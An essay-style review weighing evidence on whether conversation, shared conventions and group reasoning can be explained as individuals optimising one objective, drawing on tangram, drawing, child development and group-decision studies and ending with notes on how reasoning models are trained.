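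When people needed a remark clarified, they tended to ask the most specific question they could. A listener who cared only about their own effort would always say "Huh?", which is short and leaves the speaker to do most of the work. In the model that Dingemanse and colleagues fitted to their data, the chance of an open request such as "Huh?" was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when noise had interfered with the original remark. They see an element of altruism in the preference for specific questions. But a selfish listener might also prefer "Who?", because it is likely to get them the missing name sooner. The request and reply together were on average no longer than the remark they fixed, so repair took the pair little effort.

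Both findings fit Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's proposal that people in conversation try to minimise their joint effort. Although this principle belongs to the leading interactive theory of reference, it still involves a single objective. It differs from the individualist models in counting the effort of both people instead of one.

The repair system may also depend on people talking face to face, where ignoring a question is awkward. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes.

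### Twelve figures in six rounds

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how pairs of people come to agree on a description. They gave eight pairs of students 12 abstract figures made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. A screen separated the partners. The *director* had the figures in a particular order, and the *matcher* had to put an identical set in that order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they repeated the task six times with the figures in a new order each time.

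Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with "two arms out in front", but by the fourth round he called it "the ice skater". Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

| Round | Matcher accepted the first description | Matcher asked for more |
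|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | 55% | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 3% |
| 5 | 88% | 1% |
| 6 | 84% | 3% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because the director might, for example, correct or expand a description without waiting for a question.)

Directors could have used fewer words simply because fewer figures remained as each round went on. Descriptions shortened by about 4.6 words from one position to the next in the first round, but by only 0.4 words in the sixth, even though the number of remaining figures fell in the same way. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the partners were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because sixth-round descriptions averaged eight words and couldn't have lost 4.6 words at every step.

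The shortening of descriptions from one round to the next is much harder to explain by elimination, and it recurs in other studies. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair went from 54 words for a figure to four. The 1986 experiment can't show whether interaction causes the shortening, since every matcher could talk. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had provided better evidence in the 1960s, when they found that people shortened repeated descriptions only if their listeners could reply.

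### Listening in

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark used the figure task to test overhearers. A director and a matcher arranged 12 figures over several rounds while a third person, who heard everything but could not speak, tried to arrange them too. In one experiment the overhearers listened to a recording, and in another they sat in the same room. All three began as strangers, so the matcher and director had no shared history to draw on. The matchers still placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers.

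Schober and Clark explained that the director and matcher worked together until the matcher understood, and then moved on. An overhearer might still be looking for the skater when the matcher said "okay", or might see a kneeling man where the matcher saw a skater and have no way to say so.

Other differences could have contributed. Fay, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *How to Create Shared Symbols*, point out that listeners who don't have to respond may pay less attention. They also note that in experiments of this kind, one group practises both producing and understanding messages, while the other practises only one.

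Clark and Krych's *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* describes a related experiment that varied what the speaker could learn about the listener. Directors instructed builders in assembling ten Lego models. Some directors could talk to the builder and see the workspace, some could only talk, and some recorded their instructions on tape. Pairs who could talk were much slower when the director couldn't see the blocks, and builders working from a tape made many more errors. A director who sees a block hovering over the wrong spot can tell that an instruction has failed even before the builder speaks.

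Conversation can also help people who take no part in it. Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers made fewer errors when they listened to dialogues than when they listened to monologues. In *Overhearing Single and Multiple Perspectives* (2008), she and Sarah Mayer traced much of this benefit to hearing a figure described in more than one way. A listener who can't see the figure as a skater may be able to see it as a man carrying a tray. Multiple descriptions could help even if they all came from a single speaker. This supports the idea that several perspectives aid understanding, but it suggests that they can do so as information, without the listener taking part in any exchange.

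### Drawings that become symbols

People who describe a tangram figure already share a language. Simon Garrod and colleagues removed this advantage in *Foundations of representation* (2007) by having participants communicate a recurring set of meanings through drawings, without speech, letters or numbers. When partners could interact, they became more accurate, their drawings became simpler, and they came to use the same drawings for the same meanings.

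In a later version of the task by Fay and colleagues, one pair first drew "museum" as a dinosaur, an exhibition space and two visitors. By the sixth game they drew only the dinosaur's spine, which looks very little like a museum, so the drawing had become closer to a symbol. *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (2021) connects symbolic meaning with learning from social experience rather than with the perceptual skills people bring to a picture.

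When people repeatedly drew the same meanings without feedback from a partner, their drawings became more complicated. In Garrod's *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, participants learned from earlier drawings without interacting, and the drawings did not become systematically simpler either.

Observers who had not taken part in the 2007 experiment were worse at identifying the drawings than the people who had exchanged them. They also did worse with drawings from later games than with earlier ones, though still better than chance. The partners' simplifications had saved them effort but made the drawings harder for others to identify.

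### How an optimiser chooses words

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's 2012 *rational speech act model* explains communication as optimisation by individuals who reason about each other. Suppose a speaker and a listener can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these shapes in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

1. A literal listener, who considers only what words mean, hears "blue" and gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each.
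2. The speaker favours words that would lead this literal listener to the right object. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each succeed half the time, so the speaker uses each with probability 1/2. For the blue circle, "blue" would succeed half the time and "circle" always would, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/3.
3. A listener who reasons about this speaker compares 1/2 with 1/3. If the objects were equally likely to begin with, the probability of the blue square is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6.

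The word "blue" is equally true of the square and the circle, but a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

The speaker's objective in this model is:

U(w, o) = log L₀(o | w) − cost(w)

Here w is a word, o is the intended object, and L₀(o | w) is the probability that a literal listener gives the object on hearing the word. The first term is the listener's surprise with its sign reversed, so the speaker tries to make the intended object as unsurprising as possible while saving effort. The speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where α measures how reliably they choose the best one.

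The example set α to 1 and assumed that words take no effort to say. If α is 2, the speaker says "blue" for the circle only one time in five, and the listener's probability for the blue square rises to 0.71. The figure of 0.6 therefore depends on an assumption about how consistently people optimise.

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to divide $100 of imaginary bets among objects like these, according to which one they thought a speaker meant. The model matched the average bets very closely once it included how noticeable each object was. But Sikos and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that a model of a literal listener that also took noticeability into account predicted listeners' choices just as well. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely seemed to reason about why. So these one-off games are better evidence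 for the model's account of speaking than for its account of listening.

Silver and colleagues treat language as action that brings reward. On their account, a speaker earns a reward whenever the listener understands. This model requires only properties of the individual speaker and listener, not properties of the pair.

### How an optimiser forms a convention

A model of a single remark can't explain why a description shrinks from 41 words to eight. Robert Hawkins and colleagues extend the approach in *From partners to populations* (2023). In their model, each person is unsure how a partner will interpret an expression and revises their estimate after every exchange. A long description is safer because it contains several clues, one of which will probably work. As a speaker learns which clues work, including the others becomes a waste of effort.

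A simplified version shows why the director might switch to "the skater". Suppose the director initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the matcher sees a skater in the figure. "The skater" will work 90% of the time if the matcher sees one and 30% of the time if not. The ten-word phrase "the person who's skating with two arms out in front" will work 95% of the time in either case. If a phrase's score is its chance of working minus 0.02 per word, the long phrase scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

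The long phrase also mentions skating, so the director can notice whether the matcher questions that idea. Suppose a matcher who sees a skater accepts the idea without question 90% of the time, and a matcher who sees something else does so 30% of the time. If the two kinds of matcher are equally likely at the start, then after one such acceptance the probability that the matcher sees a skater is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

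| Acceptances so far | Probability that the matcher sees a skater | Chance that "the skater" works | Score of "the skater" | Score of the long phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

After two acceptances, the short phrase becomes the better choice. The objective is the same, but the director's beliefs about the matcher have changed.

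Hawkins and colleagues' model has a further level, which represents what people in general are likely to understand. A director who has used "the skater" with one partner will therefore return to a longer description with a stranger. If several partners in turn accept the phrase, the director begins to expect the next one to accept it too. In the model, this is how an agreement between two people becomes a convention shared by a community.

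The model also predicts that overhearers will do badly. After two acceptances, the director thinks "the skater" has an 84% chance of working. That may be about right for the matcher, but for an overhearer who sees the figure as a kneeling man, the chance is only 30%. The director has learned about the matcher and saved effort, but in a way that makes the description harder for the overhearer to understand. The gap between matcher and overhearer should widen as descriptions get shorter, as it did for the observers who saw the later drawings.

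### Interaction or information

Both accounts predict the overhearer result, for closely related reasons, so it doesn't count against the optimiser. On Clark's account, the speaker and addressee have established together that the addressee understands. On the optimiser account, the speaker has used the addressee's reactions to choose words that suit the addressee. An experiment that distinguishes between the accounts has to give two people the same information and let only one of them interact.

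Fay and colleagues came close to doing this with 60 students. Fifteen pairs played six games of the drawing task, taking turns to draw 16 meanings that were easy to confuse, such as "Brad Pitt" and "Russell Crowe". The matcher chose from a list of 20 meanings and could add to the drawing to make a request or suggestion. The other 30 students worked alone but believed they had a live partner. They watched stroke-by-stroke recordings of drawings by one member of a real pair, along with any marks the matcher had added. In alternate games they drew the meanings themselves and pressed a button to send the drawings, which nobody received.

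This design deals with the weaknesses of the earlier experiments. Everyone both drew and interpreted drawings, and everyone had a reason to pay attention.

Half of the solitary students watched first, so they could adopt the signs their supposed partner had introduced. They got better at identifying the drawings, but the real matchers, who saw the same drawings, improved about three times as steeply (a slope of 1.20 against 0.41 on the statistical model's scale). The solitary students' own drawings became simpler, but remained more complex than those of the real pairs.

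The other half of the students drew first, and their supposed partner then usually ignored what they had drawn. A student might draw a clock tower for "parliament" and then see someone else's drawing of people on benches. These students' accuracy did not clearly improve, and their drawings did not become simpler.

Fay and colleagues say that the solitary students had "exactly the same informational experience" as the real participants. The students saw the same lines on the screen, but those lines did not convey the same information to them. Suppose a real matcher drew only a dinosaur's spine in the second game, and the partner used a spine in the third. The matcher could tell from the spine that the partner had understood, and could interpret it easily, having invented it. A solitary student who had drawn a row of paintings in the second game would see the same spine but have neither advantage.

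Directors with a real partner could also see how little drawing was enough, because each drawing ended when the matcher chose a meaning, whereas solitary directors had to guess when to stop. Explicit questions seem to have mattered less, because matchers added marks in only 12% of the trials. The benefit of having an addressee therefore probably does not come only from the matcher's chance to ask for missing information. Much of it seems to come from the partner's ordinary behaviour, which is informative because it responds to what the director does.

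A second experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It separated the effects of feedback during a drawing from those of *alignment*, in which partners adopt each other's signs. Feedback mainly made the drawings simpler, while alignment mainly made communication more accurate. An optimiser would also choose alignment, because a partner is most likely to understand a sign they have just used themselves.

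Researchers can also vary what a silent listener knows. In *Do You Know What I Know?*, pairs of children matched tangram figures, and then the director worked with a new child. Some newcomers had sat beside the director during the earlier rounds, where they could see the figures. Others had sat about two metres behind, facing away, and a third group had waited outside. The study followed an experiment with adults by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, in which directors needed fewer words for a newcomer who had sat in on the conversation than for one who had heard nothing. So people can benefit from a conversation without helping to shape its descriptions. But the director also knew that the newcomer had been present, which made the earlier descriptions part of their common ground. An unnoticed overhearer might know just as much and still find the director's descriptions too long or too short.

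None of these experiments shows that interaction contributes anything beyond information. A stricter test would let overhearers privately question an assistant who knows the right figure but has never spoken to the director. If those overhearers did as well as the addressees, access to information would be enough to explain the original gap. If they still did worse after unlimited questions, the optimiser's account would be missing something about dealing directly with the speaker.

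The experiments give a reason to model the pair. The most useful information emerged only when the partners responded to each other, and a model of the listener alone would have to treat the speaker's changing words as unexplained input. However, a model that includes both people's learning rules may be enough, as with the two players who circle each other in Balduzzi and colleagues' game. In *Beyond Single-Mindedness*, Dingemanse and colleagues propose making interaction the main unit of study. This is persuasive as advice about what to include in a model, but these results give little support to their further suggestion that interaction partly constitutes cognition.

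### Conversations without an answer key

Reference games are also unusually favourable to the single-objective model. Both partners succeed if the matcher picks the right figure and both fail otherwise, so they share an objective. Any change by one partner that makes success more likely also helps the other. This makes the task a potential game, in which a single function can measure the pair's progress. Such a game can still have several good outcomes, since "the skater" and "the kneeling man" would work equally well as names for the same figure. Which name a pair adopts may depend on who spoke first.

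The experimenter supplies this objective by choosing the figures and the correct order. In the rational speech act model, the speaker likewise has an object in mind before choosing a word. Much conversation also begins with a definite goal, such as getting the salt or explaining which train to catch.

Suppose a woman tells a friend that a film disappointed her because it was too long. He suggests that she had stopped caring about the main character, and she realises that this is closer to what bothered her. We could say that she had the thought all along and his remark helped her find the words, in which case the target was fixed and misunderstanding fell. Or we could say that she formed the thought in response to him, so there was no target at the start against which to measure their progress. The reference experiments can't show which description is right, because they always begin with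 a figure that the director can already see.

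## Evidence from child development and group reasoning

Nobody can check whether two friends discussing a disappointing film found an existing thought or formed a new one, but this is easier to check when a problem has a right answer. Researchers can test people alone, let some of them talk, and then test everyone alone again. If nobody knew the answer beforehand and somebody knows it afterwards, the conversation did more than spread an answer someone already had.

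In *Gender identity, social influence and children's conversations*, Leman and Duveen describe two accounts of how children learn from each other. On the *transmission* account, a child picks up what a more advanced partner already knows. On the *construction* account, children who see a problem differently combine their views into a better one. People can also *pool* their judgements, for example by averaging two rough guesses. The average may be more accurate than either guess without containing a new idea.

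### Two wrong answers

*Conservation* is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. If an adult lays two equal sticks side by side and slides one to the right, many five- and six-year-olds say that the sticks are no longer the same length. Some say the stick that moved is longer, because it extends further to the right, and others say the other stick is longer, because it now extends further to the left.

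In *When Two Wrongs Make a Right* (1982), Ames and Murray paired children who had given conflicting wrong answers and asked them to agree on an answer. Children in comparison groups also encountered a wrong answer that contradicted their own, but it came from a model or without any partner, so they had nobody to argue with. The children who argued improved more, though their gains were modest.

Neither child in a pair knew the right answer, so imitation can't explain the improvement. The comparison groups also make it unlikely that the children improved just because they heard that another answer was possible. But the question about the sticks has only three possible answers: one is longer, the other is longer, or they are the same. If the children convince each other that both their answers are wrong, only the right one is left, and they can reach it without understanding why it is right.

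In a 1976 experiment by Willem Doise and colleagues, an adult responded to some children's mistakes about two rulers by making the opposite mistake. These children improved more than a control group. Most of their explanations were ones the adult had not offered, which helps to rule out the possibility that they were only copying the adult.

It is less clear that children need a partner to argue with. Leman and Duveen note that Russell and others had difficulty replicating Ames and Murray's result. In *Conservation through conflict*, McBride (1991) gave 136 children aged five to eight the usual tasks and read them story versions. For half of the children, the stories included two characters who gave conflicting wrong answers. These children did better on the story about length than on the ordinary length task, even though they had only listened to the disagreement. But the conflict made no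 significant difference when the stories were about liquid. Ward (1988) found in *The Role of External and Cognitive Conflict in Children’s Conservation Learning* that children learned conservation better from two adults who agreed than from two who disagreed.

Doise and Gabriel Mugny found better evidence that a partner helps children learn. They asked children to rebuild a model village at a different angle. Some worked in pairs on opposite sides of the table, and others worked alone but could walk from one side to the other. The pairs later showed more progress, even though the children working alone could also see both views. Perhaps it is easier to overlook a contradiction between two of your own impressions than a disagreement with someone who insists that you are wrong.

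### When nobody can check the answer

Disagreement can also make children's thinking worse. In *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration*, Tudge (1992) asked 162 children aged five to nine to predict whether a balance beam would tip if the experimenter removed its supports. A beam tips towards the side where the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre is larger. For example, two weights at a distance of 4 tip the beam against three at a distance of 2, because 8 is more than 6.

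None of the children knew this rule. The largest group, 52 children, counted the weights and ignored distance. The most advanced children knew that distance mattered but had no way to combine it with weight, so they guessed at the harder problems. Some children then worked alone, while others worked with a partner who used the same rule, a better one or a worse one. If partners made different predictions, they had to discuss them and agree. The experimenter never removed the supports or told the children who was right.

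When Tudge tested the children alone afterwards, they were as likely to have got worse as to have improved. Both kinds of change were still present about a month later. The children who improved mostly had a more competent partner, which fits the transmission account, but mistakes spread too. A child who only counts weights always has a definite prediction, so they may persuade a partner who has noticed distance but isn't sure how to take it into account. Tudge found that the outcome depended partly on whether the children's rules gave consistent predictions and on how far the partners came to share an understanding.

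Tudge assigned children to the conditions at random, within some constraints, so it is reasonable to conclude that the partners caused the changes. But the groups were small. To keep the data independent, he used only one child from each pair, which left 19 with a more competent partner and 18 with a less competent one.

Partners may also persuade each other for reasons unrelated to the problem. Leman and Duveen describe an earlier experiment in which children judged whether two lines in an optical illusion were the same length, and some had measuring sticks. Six- and seven-year-olds found it harder to accept the arguments of a girl with this expertise than those of a boy.

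Tudge's pairs of children adjusted to each other and often ended up further from the truth, which is awkward for the idea that understanding consists in perspectives meeting and adjusting to each other. On the optimisation view, the explanation is simple: the children's task was to agree, and agreement is a poor proxy for being right when nothing reveals mistakes. Cox and Adams's simulated learners had a similar problem when they copied random neighbours and all converged on the easier signal.

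### Learning that beliefs can be false

Some ideas, such as the idea that someone can believe something false, may be hard to acquire without other people. Scientific American describes a *false-belief test* in which pictures show two boys storing a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The test-taker then chooses between two endings, in which the boy who left returns and looks either under the bed or in the new place. Someone who understands that he has a false belief should choose the bed. Most children can pass such tests by about age five.

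In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave deaf adults and adolescents in Nicaragua a false-belief test that required little language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people there had little contact with each other. New schools then brought deaf children together, and they developed their own sign language, which younger children made richer when they joined later. The older signers, who had learned an early form of the language, used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and generally failed the test. Younger signers did much better. Over the next two years, the signers whose language developed also improved on the test.

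The older signers did worse than the younger ones despite having lived longer, so fewer years among other people can't explain the difference. The follow-up strengthens the case for language because it compares the same people at two times. But the people who learned the new signs weren't chosen at random. Someone who spends more time with fluent signers learns more words, and also more about other people's mistakes, secrets and plans. People may also start to use signs for beliefs because they have become more interested in beliefs.

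The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* accepts that the study shows language can have a causal role, but notes that false-belief tests rely on language and that understanding other minds involves more than passing them. Some evidence also suggests an earlier, non-verbal ability. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer, as if surprised, when someone with a false belief about an object's location searched where it actually was. Later attempts to replicate such results have had mixed success.

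The older signers probably learned the new signs from younger ones, which is transmission. But the language itself is a better example of construction than anything in the conservation experiments. Hearing Nicaraguans had words for beliefs, but deaf children had very little access to spoken Spanish, and they developed their sign language among themselves without being taught it by adults.

A related study bears on Davidson's claim that only communication can give a creature the idea of error. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested adult *homesigners*, deaf people who have had little or no exposure to a language and communicate with their own gestures. The homesigners had limited understanding of other people's false beliefs, but they passed tests of what someone else could see and of *representational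 change*. Tests of representational change typically ask people to recall what they believed before they discovered that they were wrong. For example, someone might expect a sweet box to contain sweets, find pencils in it, and then have to say what they had expected.

This fits Montminy's Robinson Crusoe, who learned about error from his own changing impressions. It isn't a clear counterexample to Davidson, because homesigners grow up among other people and communicate with them. Still, they can apparently recognise their own past mistakes without anything like the shared language Davidson thought necessary.

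### Mind-reading as a learning problem

A learner that reduces prediction error has a reason to learn that people can hold false beliefs. Suppose that people who didn't see an object being moved look for it in its old place nine times out of ten. A learner that expects everyone to look where the object really is might give the old place a probability of 0.1, so its error is 3.3 bits whenever someone looks there. A learner that keeps track of what each person has seen can give the old place a probability of 0.9, which cuts this error to 0.15 bits.

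Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes a general description of such a learner:

f(a) = m and m(e) = o

Here f is a learning process that takes in an agent, a, and produces a model of it, m. The model takes in the agent's surroundings, e, and produces a collection of "insights", o, about what the agent intends, feels or will do next. For example, if the agent is a child and the surroundings include an ice-cream van across the road, the model might predict that the child will cross. The learning process keeps changing as the observer gains experience.

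An observer can almost never see another person's mental states, so it can't train its model on the right answers. Cuzzolin suggests that it can instead compare its predictions of behaviour with the behaviour it observes, and learn from the rewards it gets when it acts on those predictions. When it is unsure, it should look for evidence. If a friend taps nervously on the table, for example, a careful question may reveal whether they are bored or worried.

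Cuzzolin calls this a *multi-task* problem because the observer needs several kinds of output, and none of them is always the most important. Someone who sees a friend grimace over a cup of coffee wants to know what the friend feels, while a driver who sees a child at the kerb wants to know what the child will do. A learner with these tasks may have several objectives, but a designer could also add its errors on all of them into a single objective. Cuzzolin also separates actions that seek information from those that seek reward, while expected free energy combines both in one quantity. So the proposal leaves open whether mind-reading needs more than one objective.

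The Nicaraguan study poses a different problem for this kind of model. The older signers had watched people act on false beliefs for decades, so they had plenty of data, yet they did badly on the test. One explanation is that behaviour alone gives few clues about which hidden cause to look for, and that a sign for "think" works like the hints in Gülçehre and Bengio's experiments. If so, other people change what the learner can discover without changing its objective.

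### Two people looking at one screen

In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues studied pooling in a much simpler setting. Two people saw two brief displays of striped patches, one display containing a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person privately picked the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they talked and made a joint choice.

The researchers' model explains how talking could help. Suppose the true difference in contrast is 1 unit. Each person senses it with some random error, and their *sensitivity*, s, is 1 divided by the typical size of that error. Each then reports their impression as a multiple of their own typical error, which works as a measure of confidence. On average the reports are s₁ and s₂, each with a typical error of 1. If the pair add up their reports, the average is s₁ + s₂. The typical error grows only to √2, because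 the two errors sometimes cancel. The pair's sensitivity is therefore:

s = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The percentages in this table are the chances of choosing correctly when the true difference is 1 unit and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Members' sensitivities | Better member alone | Pair that adds up confidence | Pair with the best possible weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 (84%) | 1.41 (92%) | 1.41 (92%) |
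| 1 and 0.6 | 1 (84%) | 1.13 (87%) | 1.17 (88%) |
| 1 and 0.3 | 1 (84%) | 0.92 (82%) | 1.04 (85%) |

Two equally good observers do better together than either does alone. But if one observer's sensitivity is less than about 0.41 times the other's, the pair does worse than its better member. The last column shows that even a poor observer has some useful information. The pair does worse because it gives the poorer observer's confidence too much weight, since people report how sure they feel without knowing how reliable they are compared with their partner.

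The pairs that Bahrami and colleagues studied followed this pattern. Pairs whose members were similarly sensitive and could talk freely outperformed their better member, even without being told which answers were right. Pairs whose members had very different sensitivities did worse than their better member.

Asher Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained a similar gain from people who never interacted. After people had answered alone, he paired those of similar ability and took the answer of the more confident person in each pair. These artificial pairs did better than their better member.

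We should expect this in the model above, because with two people Koriat's rule always makes the same choice as adding up confidence. Suppose Ann favours the first display with a confidence of 1.5 and Bob favours the second with a confidence of 0.6. The total favours the first display by 0.9, and Koriat's rule also picks it because Ann is more confident. If they agree, both rules give their shared answer. So two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 could reach 1.41 together without talking, as long as someone could compare their confidence.

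Koriat also found that the method backfires on questions that most people get wrong. Asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, someone who chose Sydney might well be more confident than someone who chose Canberra. Pooling works best when people make different mistakes, so adding a second person with the same misconception doesn't cancel the error.

Koriat's result makes it hard to argue that the gain in Bahrami's experiment depended on anything special about interaction. Conversation may still help in a more modest way, by giving people a common scale for confidence, since one person's "fairly sure" may mean the same as another's "no idea". Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) analysed conversations from this kind of task and found that pairs gained more when they came to use the same expressions for their confidence.

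### Four cards

Reasoning problems are a better test of construction, because most people give the same wrong answers. In the *Wason selection task*, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side.

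The answer is E and 7, because a vowel with an odd number is the only combination that breaks the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows an even number to have any letter on the other side.

In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the Wason selection task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. The right cards were chosen by 9% of the students working alone and 75% of the groups. Majority voting or averaging would not produce this result when nearly everyone is wrong.

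If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, a group of five has a 38% chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of including at least one of them, and a group of six has a 43% chance. The groups succeeded much more often than they would have if each had needed such a member. The 9% figure is uncertain because it represents only three students. If the true rate were 22%, the chances would be 71% and 77%, and the result could be explained entirely by members passing on a solution they had found alone. But other experiments with this version of the task also find that only about one person in ten solves it. Moshman and Geil also asked the members of some groups to answer alone first, and a few of these groups succeeded although none of their members had chosen the right cards.

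For example, one student might choose only E and be able to explain why the 4 is useless, while another chooses E, 4 and 7 and can explain why the 7 matters. Both are wrong, but if each accepts the other's reason, they will choose E and 7, an answer neither started with.

Arguments about reasoning problems also seem to work differently from confidence in the perception experiments. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) found that a group member with the right answer to a reasoning problem nearly always persuaded the others, even when that person was not the most confident. Many of the others could then solve similar problems alone, so they had learned more than the answer. The children in Tudge's study had no such advantage, because they couldn't prove to each other how the beam would behave.

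Someone who models learning as optimisation can explain most of this evidence as better search. Every group member wants the right answer, each suggests possibilities that the others have missed, and good arguments eliminate mistakes. Bengio expects groups to find ideas faster this way when they can judge the parts of a solution separately. The explanation assumes that people can recognise a good argument they could not yet produce themselves, which is plausible because many problems are easier to check than to solve.

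It is less clear whether the group does anything that a patient individual could not. Five students who talk for ten minutes have fifty minutes of thinking between them, so a fair comparison would give each solitary student fifty minutes. Until someone makes that comparison, the result supports the argumentative theory of reasoning less strongly than the gap between 9% and 75% suggests.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

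People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores. This factor also predicted how well groups would do on a further, more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

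The researchers then correlated this factor with several features of the groups. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with collective intelligence |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Highest intelligence of any member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Inequality in speaking turns | −0.41 |

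In the test of social sensitivity, people judged someone's emotions from a photograph of the eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher on the group tasks, largely because the women did better on this test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

The study found a small positive correlation with average IQ, but its figures are often taken to mean that members' ability hardly matters. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it for a correlation of about zero. Later work has disputed that the correlation is even small. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and concluded that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the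 number of women. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in the same year and questioned whether there was a general factor at all.

Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) replied with an analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a collective-intelligence factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. Their analysis had much more data than any of the earlier papers, but how much members' ability appears to matter also depends on which tasks the groups do, how researchers measure the way they work together, and how much members differ in ability. For example, if every member of every group were equally intelligent, intelligence could not explain any difference between the groups, however important it was.

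The correlations also do not establish that taking turns makes groups smarter. A group may find it easier to let everyone speak when it is doing well, and one person may take over when it is struggling. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some groups to a rule that equalises speaking time. Even if the rule helped, the reason might be that it pools members' knowledge, since a quiet member who knows the answer can share it only if the others let them speak.

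### When the standard of a good answer changes

Optimising a single objective can produce answers that nobody had before. AlphaZero found new opening sequences in Go by pursuing a single reward, so a pair of children could also discover conservation by searching for an answer that removes their disagreement. It is harder to explain in this way how a discussion changes what the participants count as a good answer.

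In a study of moral reasoning, Leman and Duveen told children aged about nine two stories adapted from Piaget. John breaks six cups that he didn't know were behind a door, and David breaks one cup while trying to get sweets. Of 191 children, 111 thought David was naughtier, 65 chose John, and 15 thought they were equally naughty. The researchers then formed 60 pairs, each with one child who had chosen David and one who had chosen John, and asked each pair to decide together. Most pairs agreed that David was naughtier.

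A child who judges by damage and then switches their answer from John to David seems to have adopted a different standard, on which intentions matter more. The switch doesn't correct an error by the child's original standard, since six broken cups are still worse than one. Leman and Duveen point out that, for Piaget, these are alternative ways to justify moral judgements, and that neither is superior in advance.

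A defender of single objectives can say that the child had a deeper aim, such as predicting whom adults would blame or reaching agreement. A child who only wanted to agree should go back to answering John when asked alone, while a child who wanted to predict adults should change their answer if the adults around them punished accidents severely. The experiment can't distinguish between these aims, because the researchers recorded the answer each pair agreed on and did not ask the children again separately.

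## Evidence from artificial systems

We know at least the training objective of an artificial system, because engineers wrote it down, whereas we have to guess what a child is aiming for when they change their mind about John and David. Researchers can also change the system's objective, interfere with its internal activity, or make several copies of it exchange messages.

### What capable models show

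In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. For four points, the maximum is five pairs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds that similar models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

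*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out some working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. They first learn to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for correct answers. Their success is strong evidence that training on simple numerical objectives can produce broad abilities. It supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis in one way, since these abilities extend well beyond a single game. But the models learn much of what they build on by predicting human text, which Silver and colleagues expected to be limiting.

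The same success is weaker evidence of how the finished models work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that such models work but suspects they mostly do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". A correct proof is compatible with both views and doesn't show whether the model is an internal optimiser.

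A single objective did not produce these models either. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) lists three stages of training, and the makers of reasoning models add a fourth.

| Stage | What training improves |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Prediction of the next token in a vast body of text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prediction of the next token in examples of good answers |
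| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A score that estimates which answers people prefer |
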